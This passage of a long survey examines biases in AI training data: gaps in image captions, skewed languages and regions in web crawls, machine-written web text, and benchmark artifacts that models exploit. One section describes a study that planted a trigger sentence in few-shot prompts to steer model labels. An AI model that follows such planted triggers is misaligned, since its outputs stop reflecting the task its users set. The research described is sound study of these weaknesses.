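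| Kind of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negations | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Relations in time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for counts and positions, and workers supplied more of both but hardly ever mentioned time. Mentions of negation rose from 2 percent under COCO's instructions to 52 percent when the instructions asked for it, and mentions of time rose from 2 to 44 percent. The increase for time overstates how much of the omission was due to habit, because COCO told workers not to describe what might have happened before or afterwards.

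Requiring longer captions was less effective than asking annotators directly for the missing information. When Kamath and colleagues kept COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words, the shares of captions with counts and with spatial relations roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or a relation in time.

Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model from scratch on such captions, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples. Of these, 39 percent involved counting, the same share their instructions had produced. The model's counting accuracy rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after the same amount of training on LLaVA's usual data. The difference is about 19 of the 507 test questions, so there is still only slight evidence that better captions fix the problem.

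For negation, the instructions also have to specify which absences matter. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* that noting the absence of a basketball is usually correct but useless. They collected 12,118 images with captions limited to missing safety features, such as the guard on an angle grinder or a worker's face shield. They report that current models struggle to describe what is missing even in this narrower task.

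Developers increasingly use models instead of people to write captions, but this does not remove the bias. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text. Kamath and colleagues estimate that 6.0 percent of that training data contains correct counts and 4.7 percent correct spatial relations, but only 1.4 percent contains negations and 0.6 percent relations in time. Of these, the developers had requested only counts and positions, and GPT-4 had learned from human writing to leave out the others. It also introduced errors, such as placing an object on the left when it was on the right. A model that is bad at spatial relations because of the captions it was trained on can therefore pass that weakness on through the captions it writes.

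### How newer models score

The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, and the best of them already got nearly all the spatial and temporal questions right. *Lost in Space?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen series get almost everything right on What'sUp, the benchmark Kamath and colleagues used for their spatial questions. The pictures in What'sUp show two household objects without distractions.

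Newer models still make many errors on harder spatial tests. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 42.9 percent of questions about spatial relations correctly, compared with 88.6 percent for people. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 judged "in front of" correctly 93 percent of the time, but "right of" only 83 percent and "left of" 76 percent. Caption writers avoid left and right more than any other spatial relations, and Kamath and colleagues found that these were also the hardest for older models.

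Models show a similar split between easy and hard pictures when they count objects. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 96 percent of artificial pictures with fewer than 60 dots, but for only 51 percent of pictures in FSC-147, a set of photographs of many similar objects. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72 and 24 percent. On *HoloCount* (2026), which combines many kinds of counting tasks, the best model averaged 76.9 percent. But progress on crowded pictures has been fast. Gemini 2.5 Pro never gave the exact number on that benchmark's densest pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did for 49 percent of them.

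These scores are weaker evidence about reporting bias than the CLIP results, because a model can miscount a crowd when it cannot separate the people in the picture, whatever its captions contained. The omission seems to have lasted longest for negation, since the best score in Kamath and colleagues' comparison was o1's 64.7 percent and Jiang and colleagues' models still struggled in 2026.

The developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell what produced the improvement. Targeted data is a likely cause. Molmo's developers deliberately collected data on counts and positions, and their model did far better on both than LLaVA-1.5 did. If the closed models improved in the same way, their scores are consistent with the finding that ordinary web captions were not enough. The scores still show that the gap isn't permanent for models trained on a combination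 of web data and other data.

### Learning from omissions

The pattern of what people leave out is informative. Someone who knows that writers mention only unusual colours can infer from "a green banana" that bananas are usually some other colour. Gordon and Van Durme proposed searching text for sentences that reveal such expectations. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs.

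Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) made this idea exact in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They asked whether a model that knows only the probabilities of texts could work out that one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is. They began with an unrealistically simple writer, who picks sentences at random from all those that are true. In a situation *w* with *n*(*w*) true sentences, each has probability 1/*n*(*w*), so

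P(*x* then *y*) = average of 1/*n*(*w*)² over situations, counting only those where *x* and *y* are both true

P(*x* then *x*) = the same average, counting every situation where *x* is true

The two are equal only if *y* is true in every situation where *x* is true, which is the definition of entailment.

Their more realistic writer follows Grice and avoids saying what the reader already knows. After sentence *x*, the probability of *y* is proportional to exp(α*I* − *c*), where *I* is the new information in *y*, *c* is the effort of writing it, and α is how much the writer values being informative. If *x* entails *y*, then *I* is zero. Ending the text also adds no information, so the ratio between the probabilities of writing *y* and of stopping depends only on the effort each takes. The same is true of writing *y* a second time. This gives a test for entailment:

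P(*x* then *y*) / P(*x* then stop) = P(*y* then *y*) / P(*y* then stop)

An ideal language model of such writers' text could detect entailment because they don't write redundant sentences. But estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. So a model has to generalise from the sentences it has seen to new ones.

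Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* The models' probabilities could be used to detect entailment well above chance on several datasets, and generally more reliably when the models were better at predicting text. But on most of the data, the models rated entailed sentences as more likely than other sentences, when the theory predicted they would be less likely.

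The theory had assumed that people never repeat themselves, so Merrill and colleagues looked for redundant sentences in books, news, reviews and other text. Between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences followed from the five before them, whereas the theory predicted at most about 0.001 percent. Writers repeat a point for emphasis, summarise, and draw conclusions from an argument. Merrill and colleagues suspect that explanations account for the reversal, but they have no complete theory of it. Sentences involving "and" and "or" followed the original prediction. A learner can therefore extract meaning from what people choose to write, but a simple version of Grice's maxims does not describe those choices accurately enough.

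There is also a limit that no description of writers can remove. Suppose a writer says nothing about whether *A* or *B* is the case. By Bayes' rule, the odds after this silence are

P(*A* | silence)/P(*B* | silence) = P(*A*)/P(*B*) × P(silence | *A*)/P(silence | *B*)

If writers mention the colour of 1 percent of yellow bananas and 39 percent of green ones, a caption that omits the colour raises the odds that the banana is yellow from 9 to 1 to about 15 to 1. But people leave out a cat's position just as often when it is to the left of a dog as when it is to the right, so the omission doesn't change the odds of either position. To learn what "left" looks like, a model needs captions that use the word or data collected for the purpose. Captions that use "left" are a small part of the 0.1 percent of LAION that describes spatial relations.

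## Which languages, places and people web corpora over-represent

Writers leave out some of what they know, and many people write nothing for the web. A model trains on a published page only if a crawler (the software that gathers pages) finds it, the site's owner permits crawling, and a filter keeps the page. Each of these steps favours some languages, places and people over others.

### Who is online and what the crawler finds

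In 2025, 85 percent of people in cities used the internet, compared with 58 percent of rural people and 14 percent of rural people in low-income countries. These figures come from *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ratio of urban to rural use had fallen only from 1.6 to 1.5 in four years. The figures include people who only read online, so they don't measure the inequality in how much urban and rural people write there.

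In July 2026, English was the main language of 40.6 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Turkish had 1.3 percent, and Persian and Arabic had about 0.7 percent each. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) compared such shares with each language's share of the world's speakers. English had 42 percent of the pages and 18 percent of the speakers, Chinese had 5.6 and 14.3 percent, and Arabic had 0.7 and 4.1 percent. English therefore had about 14 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

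It is unclear how much of this imbalance comes from the web itself. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20 percent of all web pages, Chinese at 19 percent and Hindi at 3.8 percent. Some of its figures are estimates. It puts Chinese at 2.8 percent and Hindi at 0.75 percent on the million most visited sites, so a crawler that favours popular sites would miss most of the material in both languages. If the estimates for the whole web are roughly right, Common Crawl greatly over-represents English.

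Common Crawl's statistics also partly show where pages come from, based on their web addresses. In early 2026, 29.7 percent of pages had European country domains (such as .de), 8.9 percent had Asian ones, 3.0 percent had South American ones and 0.6 percent had African ones. Another 45 percent ended in .com or .net and could be from anywhere, so the real African share is probably higher.

In the same statistics, the European share fell from 22.8 percent in 2012 to 6.0 percent in 2013, then rose to 21.5 percent by 2017. Europe's part of the web can hardly have shrunk and regrown that fast, so most of the change must come from how Common Crawl chose its pages.

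Common Crawl has started some of its crawls from the 60 million highest-ranked hosts and domains and followed links up to six steps from there, which favours sites that other sites link to. A rule against overloading servers has the opposite effect, and Common Crawl warns that its archive tends to contain too few pages from highly ranked domains. It also added two to three million addresses in 130 less-represented languages to these crawls.

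Since October 2024, the foundation has also asked volunteers for URLs of pages in languages other than English. Vaughan, one of its engineers, reported that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 URLs. The crawler can follow links from each one, but a single crawl contains billions of pages.

Some languages may have little text for a crawler to find. *Infini-News* (2026) describes Common Crawl's separate archive of news articles, which gains millions of articles a month in each of English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian. Five low-resource languages (languages with little digital text) gain roughly 10,000 to a million times fewer, and in some months the crawler finds no publisher in them.

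### Which sites refuse

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, versus 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites had added many of these rules since September 2023, while misinformation sites had changed little.

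If every refusal applied to a developer's crawler, 40.0 percent of the reputable sites and 90.9 percent of the misinformation sites would remain, and the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable ones would rise by a factor of about 2.3. The effect on any one corpus is probably smaller, because a site may block one company's crawler but allow another's, older crawls still contain pages from before the refusals, and some developers pay publishers for their articles. But a new crawl can be a worse sample of the news than an old one even if it is larger.

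### What filters keep

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects, and early filters were crude. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. Other developers trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) applied a reconstruction of GPT-3's classifier to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher.

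Newer corpora still use quality scores, though not always in every language. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a family of open language models, starts from a multilingual corpus based on Common Crawl. For 20 languages with plenty of text, including Russian, Arabic and Persian, it keeps only the 10 or 33 percent of documents with the highest quality scores. For all other languages, it selects documents at random. Random selection avoids favoring one kind of writer, but it preserves any imbalance already in the crawl.

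Wang and colleagues, who trained CLIP-style models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs, also measured the downsides of filtering. They built three datasets of five billion pairs each. The first was a random sample of pairs with English text, the second contained English pairs selected by a CLIP model, and the third contained pairs selected by a classifier they trained. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained on each dataset. The second test uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from around the world. The models have to identify where each photograph was taken.

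| Training data | ImageNet | Origin of household items |
|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 75.7 | 27.5 |
| Selected by CLIP | 76.1 | 17.2 |
| Selected by the classifier | 73.6 | 12.2 |

Filtering with CLIP raised accuracy on ImageNet by less than half a point but lowered it by 10 points on the other test. This is likely because CLIP gives low scores to pairs showing objects that were rare in its own training data, so it discards many correct captions. A developer who checked the filter only on ImageNet would have concluded that it helped.

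The imbalances from successive steps multiply. For two groups *a* and *b*,

pages(*a*)/pages(*b*) = people(*a*)/people(*b*) × *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ

where each *k* is how many times more material from *a* than from *b* gets through one step, relative to what reached it. If *a* has an advantage of 1.5 at each of four steps, it ends up with about five times as many pages per person. As with reporting bias, collecting more pages in the same way leaves the ratio unchanged.

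### Ten times as much data

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested what a larger corpus changes by training models on all 100 billion pairs and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. All models received the same amount of training. The researchers removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter the pairs by quality or language.

The language test measured how often a model failed to match a picture with its caption, using 3,600 pictures with captions that people had written in 36 languages. The low-resource group was Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu. The table gives results for the largest network, in percent or percentage points.

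| Measure | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching errors, low-resource languages | 86.6 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| Matching errors, other languages | 53.4 | 43.1 | 41.8 |
| Errors in naming an object's country of origin | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| Accuracy gap between world regions | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy gap between rich and poor homes | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Pictures matched to "male" rather than "female" | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |

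The last tenfold increase removed 2.8 points of error in low-resource languages and 1.3 points in the others. As a share of the remaining error, the reductions were closer, at 3.7 and 3.0 percent. Still, results at this scale improved for rarer languages and places, but hardly at all on common English-language tests.

More data did not reliably reduce the preference for "male". Wang and colleagues measured it by giving the models random ImageNet pictures and checking which of the two words matched better. Most of these pictures show animals or objects, so the test mainly shows which word a model defaults to when neither fits. With more data, the preference rose slightly in the smallest network, fell slightly in the middle one and hardly changed in the largest. The researchers also tested how closely the models matched men's and women's faces to paired occupations, such as "secretary" and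 "manager" or "nurse" and "doctor". More data did not weaken those associations either.

Both results make sense because a larger corpus gathered in the same way contains more examples of everything, but in the same proportions. About 0.036 percent of the pairs are in Telugu, which is 3.6 million pairs in the medium dataset and 36 million in the large one. With the larger dataset, the largest network's error at finding the right picture for a Telugu caption fell from 84.4 to 79.6 percent. If captions on the web call a pictured manager a man three times as often as a woman, they do so in all three datasets, because the smaller ones are random samples of the largest. A larger corpus can therefore correct errors that come from having too few examples, but it does not remove skewed associations, just as a larger sample does not remove selection error in Meng's formula.

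Extra data improve coverage only if they contain enough of what was missing. Māori accounts for about 0.001 percent of the image-caption pairs, so a tenfold increase in data should have raised the number of Māori pairs from roughly 100,000 to a million, but the largest network still failed to find the right caption about 99 percent of the time.

The gaps between places also closed less than the language results might suggest. Wang and colleagues measured regional differences with GeoDE, a set of photographs of everyday objects taken by people in six world regions. Like Dollar Street, GeoDE consists of pictures taken for the collection rather than gathered from the web. In the largest network, the GeoDE gap narrowed by 0.4 points before rounding, but more because accuracy fell slightly on pictures from Europe than because it rose on pictures from Africa. The result for the middle-sized network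 is more encouraging, since accuracy rose from 91.8 to 93.5 percent for Africa and from 95.8 to 96.2 percent for Europe.

On Dollar Street, the largest network named 34.1 percent of objects correctly in the poorest homes and 66.1 percent in the richest. Ten times as much data added 0.2 points for the poorest homes, and in the middle-sized network the gap between the poorest and richest homes widened slightly. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces disparities, but for income, these numbers give that conclusion little support. Part of the gap may come from the test, because its labels are ImageNet categories and may fit objects in rich homes better.

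Increasing a low-resource language's share of the training data can help more than adding data in the original proportions. Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven low-resource languages to 1 percent of the training examples, partly by repeating pairs. For the middle-sized network trained on 10 billion pairs, this cut the error rate for finding Filipino captions from 72.9 to 62.7 percent. Training on 100 billion pairs in the original proportions cut it only to 71.4 percent. Hindi barely benefited from the new proportions, and accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly.

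Changing the proportions of the data also changed the associations. In the network trained on 100 billion pairs, the new mix of languages reduced the gender preference from 35.5 to 32.7 points from an even split. CLIP's filter had a larger effect, with a preference 14 points from even, compared with 31 for random English pairs. The same filter removed much of the material needed to recognise where household items came from, so a filter can reduce one imbalance while making another worse.

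### Text written by machines

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a language model. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of text. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

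The difficulty is that programs for detecting machine-written text make many mistakes. Suppose a detector flags a fraction *s* of machine-written pages and, wrongly, a fraction *e* of human-written ones. If machines wrote a fraction θ of all pages, it will flag

flagged = θ*s* + (1 − θ)*e*, so θ = (flagged − *e*)/(*s* − *e*)

If a detector catches 72 percent of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human-written ones, and flags a quarter of all pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or 30 percent. If it caught only 36 percent of machine-written pages, the same number of flags would imply a share of 65 percent.

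Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors for English and one for other languages. They estimated *e* from pages crawled before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of those pages, and it flagged only two. They estimated *s* from collections of text of known origin. This estimate is less reliable because much of that text came from 2023 models, and newer models may be harder or easier to detect. The main detector found only 36 percent of the machine-written text in languages other than English, so the estimates for those languages are particularly uncertain.

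Visokay and colleagues report that the company Graphite found the machine-written share of new English-language articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The machine-written share of all pages can still rise as new pages join or replace older ones that people wrote.

Machine-written text is also unevenly distributed. Visokay and colleagues found it on 32.8 percent of English-only pages and 17.0 percent of pages with no English. It appeared on 29.5 percent of .com pages but only about 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages. The share was 11.6 percent on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5 percent on the least central. The least central sites, where one would most expect variety, belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a hair salon in Germany.

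This weakens the convergence claim because mixing sources removes their quirks only if the quirks differ. Thousands of small sites may look like thousands of sources, but if their owners all use the same few models, they will share those models' habits. The models in turn learned from earlier web pages. Suppose that 70 percent of human-written stories about surgeons feature a man, and that models write 90 percent of theirs that way. If models write 24 percent of the stories, the share in the corpus is

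0.76 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.90 = 0.748

or about 75 percent. A model that reproduced the human proportion exactly, as Huh and colleagues expect larger models to do, would leave it at 70 percent. Its stories would still add no new evidence about surgeons, although the corpus would be larger.

The 24 percent includes text that people wrote and a model only edited. Machine-written pages can also contain new facts, such as a salon's correct prices and opening hours. The figure describes the crawl, and developers can use older snapshots or try to filter out machine-written pages. But filtering would introduce another imbalance. Among pages from before 2022, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of those in English only and 28.5 percent of those that combined English with another language. Deleting every flagged page would therefore remove human-written bilingual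 pages at about six times the rate of English-only ones.

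## Whether large language models still use benchmark artifacts

Benchmark artifacts such as SNLI's "nobody" cue hardly matter in pretraining, because a benchmark is a tiny part of a web corpus, but they can affect a model in other ways. Developers often *fine-tune* a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller labelled dataset that may contain an artifact. Users often put a few solved examples in the prompt, and those examples may share a misleading cue. Test questions can also contain clues to their answers, which a model can pick up using only general patterns in how people write tests.

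### Word overlap and its exceptions

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied fine-tuning on MultiNLI. In that dataset, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise usually follows from it. They counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contained a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could use negation as a second shortcut for those pairs without giving up the first.

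The HANS dataset contains 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates to test whether models assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". A model that relies on overlap predicts that every hypothesis follows, so it gets only half of the pairs right.

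BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, came close to this pattern after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. It was right about nearly all the hypotheses that followed from their premises but did far worse than chance on the others, and it failed on every pair that only swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the fine-tuning data, citing earlier evidence that BERT could tell subjects from objects.

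A year later, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretraining did help. They fine-tuned every model on MultiNLI for longer than usual. The table gives accuracy in percent, and chance on HANS is 50 percent.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, untrained | none | 67.9 | 49.9 |
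| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a few exceptions in the fine-tuning data. They counted 727 pairs that contradict the overlap rule among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, less than 0.2 percent. They deleted pairs whose hypothesis did not follow from the premise, starting with those with the most overlap between the two. After they removed 6.4 percent of the data, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) also supports this explanation, since extra training on minority examples improved BERT's score on HANS while slightly lowering its score on MultiNLI.

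So pretraining had made these models better at learning from rare counterexamples, but had not taught them to ignore word overlap. It did not help when the counterexamples were missing or too hard to learn from. PAWS, a test of whether two questions mean the same, contains pairs with the same words in a different order. Pretrained models scored between 36 and 43 percent on it, and a BERT without pretraining scored 41 percent, even though their fine-tuning data included 247 similar pairs. The sentences in PAWS are longer and more complicated than those in HANS. Even after training on 12,000 PAWS examples, the models barely reached 90 percent, whereas on HANS they quickly reached 100.

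### Fine-tuning newer models on flawed data

Newer models can also lose an ability when the fine-tuning data contain no counterexamples. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on checking scientific claims. The model has to classify the evidence it receives as supporting a claim, refuting it or not being enough to decide.

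Dataset builders can easily produce "not enough" examples by replacing the evidence with a fixed placeholder, but a model can then classify those examples by detecting the placeholder, without using any evidence. Examples are harder when the passage is on the right topic but does not settle the claim. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly classified 96.3 percent of 54 such examples that people had checked. After fine-tuning on data in which every "not enough" example used the placeholder, it correctly classified 1.1 percent of them, while still scoring perfectly on placeholder examples.

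The first figure slightly overstates the original model's ability, because the model answered "not enough" for 45.3 percent of all test cases when the right share was 34.5 percent. Fine-tuning on a mixture of easy and hard examples corrected this bias, and the model still recognised 85.6 percent of the checked cases. Qiu and colleagues chose the placeholder as an extreme case, so the experiment shows what a flawed dataset can do but does not measure how often this happens.

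Weaker cues have less predictable effects. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in 10 or 90 percent of the fine-tuning examples for three Llama 3 models. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date. In another, every correct answer to a maths problem lay between 1 and 5. Accuracy often fell when the cue was more common, but sometimes stayed level or rose. No fine-tuning method was the most robust on every task.

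### Cues in the prompt

A model can also pick up a shortcut from a prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave older models four labelled reviews and added a trigger to the end of every review that had one of the two labels. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews whose correct label was the other one.

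When the sentence was the trigger, the accuracy of Meta's OPT-13B on film reviews fell from 96.0 to 62.3 percent. Accuracy changed by less than 7 points when the trigger appeared only in the prompt or only in the test reviews, so the models must have linked it to the label.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. On film reviews, the trigger sentence lowered OPT-13B's score by 33.7 points and the much smaller OPT-1.3B's by 21.8. On product reviews, it lowered the larger model's score by 34.6 points and the smaller model's by 49.8. It is also debatable whether following the trigger is a mistake, because four examples in which a sentence always accompanies one label fit the rule "look for the sentence" as well as they fit "judge the opinion".

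Ordinary examples in a prompt can also mislead a model. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several language models on HANS without fine-tuning them. LLaMA-2 70B correctly classified 40.7 percent of the reworded hypotheses that did not follow from their premises. With three random MultiNLI examples in the prompt, it correctly classified only 3.6 percent of these, but all of the hypotheses that did follow. Its accuracy on a balanced sample of MultiNLI stayed at 58 percent, well above the 33 percent it would have scored by always answering "entailment", so it was not simply giving that answer every time. The examples seem to have made it rely on the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

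GPT-4 did much better. Without examples, it was right about every reworded hypothesis that did not follow from the premise. But it was right about only 73.5 percent of pairs in which the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise and did not follow from it. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not imply it.

Yuan and colleagues also added irrelevant truths such as "and green is not red" to the ends of MultiNLI hypotheses, which should not change any label. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent. They attribute the drop to the model using negation as a shortcut. But repeating phrases without negation, such as "red is red", five times in the premise also lowered accuracy, to 67.4 percent, so part of the drop probably comes from the text being strange.

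### Answering without the question

The third route requires no flawed examples. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) removed the questions from three multiple-choice tests and had four language models choose among the options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5 percent, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible ending to a passage. People wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the right answers.

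Namjoo and colleagues looked for such differences between true and false answers in TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test that they had partly solved without its questions. Their classifier used six features of the answers, including length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell from 68.9 to 62.5 percent. They ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks. In HaluEval QA, the classifier could tell a random true answer from a random false one 97.3 percent of the time, largely because false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. HaluBench, a later benchmark, includes 10,000 of these items with their labels, so it has the same artifact. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, was at the other extreme, with a figure of 50.9 percent, almost exactly chance.

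Namjoo and colleagues reduced TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 by removing the pairs that most strengthened the cues, which lowered the same probability from 0.715 to 0.528. But they warn that some of the removed signal is about truth. TruthfulQA's questions concern popular misconceptions, so the true answer often has to deny something.

### Guessing the missing question

A model can also work out the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only option that mentions a drink. It could also notice that the other three do not break down naturally, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. Both methods select the can, but the second uses the knowledge that the item is meant to test.

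The 2024 study found some evidence of the second route. In 43 cases, LLaMA-2 wrote a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the right option. Its question matched the meaning of the original in 42 percent of those cases. The models also did worse on two of the three tests when they saw one option at a time, so they had been comparing the options and not just reacting to suspicious words.

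*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test with 12 newer models that could write out their reasoning before answering. Without seeing the questions, GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7 percent of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions with mostly four options. Reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was absent.

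The researchers then read 180 of the written explanations. In some, the models relied on shallow cues, for example by picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83 percent of the time if it chose the right option and 9 percent of the time if it chose the wrong one.

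That difference is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model picks the right option because of a shallow cue and then invents a question to fit it, that question is still more likely to resemble the original than one invented to fit a wrong option. The explanations may also leave out what influenced the answer, although they passed the researchers' checks, including one that tested whether the models mentioned cues planted among the options.

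*BenchMarker* counts an item as having a shortcut only if models choose correctly without seeing the question and the question they guess does not match the original. This rule is stricter than choices-only accuracy, which by itself would have exaggerated the problem. Under the stricter rule, the highest figure the paper reports for any of 12 benchmarks is 21 percent of items.

### Memorised test items

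Models may instead succeed because their pretraining data included the test. Using a search engine, *BenchMarker* found nearly exact copies of 47 percent of TruthfulQA's items on the web. Models tended to be more accurate on items with copies online, although those items may also be easier.

Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested for memorisation by keeping each question but replacing all four options with copies of the right answer, leaving them blank or removing them. A model could then name the right letter only if it remembered the item. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely, but the test would miss a model that had memorised the answer options in a different order.

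Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, compared the two explanations in eight language models. They deleted all the nouns from inference items, which often leaves too little for a person to judge. A model might still succeed because it remembers the item, or because words such as "not" remain in the hypothesis. They measured how much of its advantage over chance a model keeps:

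share retained = (score without nouns − chance) / (full score − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3 percent. A model that scores 90 percent on full sentences and 73 percent with the nouns removed therefore retains 70 percent of its above-chance accuracy (39.7 of 56.7 points).

The study compared MultiNLI with ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and left fewer cues. It also included 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, too recent for any of the models to have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some using MultiNLI's instructions and examples and others using instructions to avoid its known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the percentage retained without nouns.

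| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | New, MultiNLI style | New, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |

Every model kept more of its performance on new items in MultiNLI's style than on new items without its cues. Memorisation cannot explain this, since none of the models had seen either kind of item. When the researchers deleted every word except nouns and verbs, which also removed words like "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models they tested. The two kinds of item also differ in length, but length alone would not obviously produce the reversal.

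Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. The data contained the premises of more than 70 percent of the items in two of ANLI's three rounds, but only 21 percent of MultiNLI's. If training on the premises helped, results should have been more robust on ANLI than on MultiNLI. They then made 80 comparisons between items whose premises were in the data and items whose premises were not. Only seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

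The results on MultiNLI itself are less consistent. When nouns were removed, the two OLMo models and Qwen lost less accuracy on items that a classifier could label from the hypothesis alone than on other items. GPT-4o lost more on those items, and Grok and Mistral showed no reliable difference. The training data for GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral are private, so these models may have memorised parts of MultiNLI. Grok was the only model that reasoned before answering and the only one that kept nearly as much accuracy on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but it was tested on only 400 items from each benchmark.

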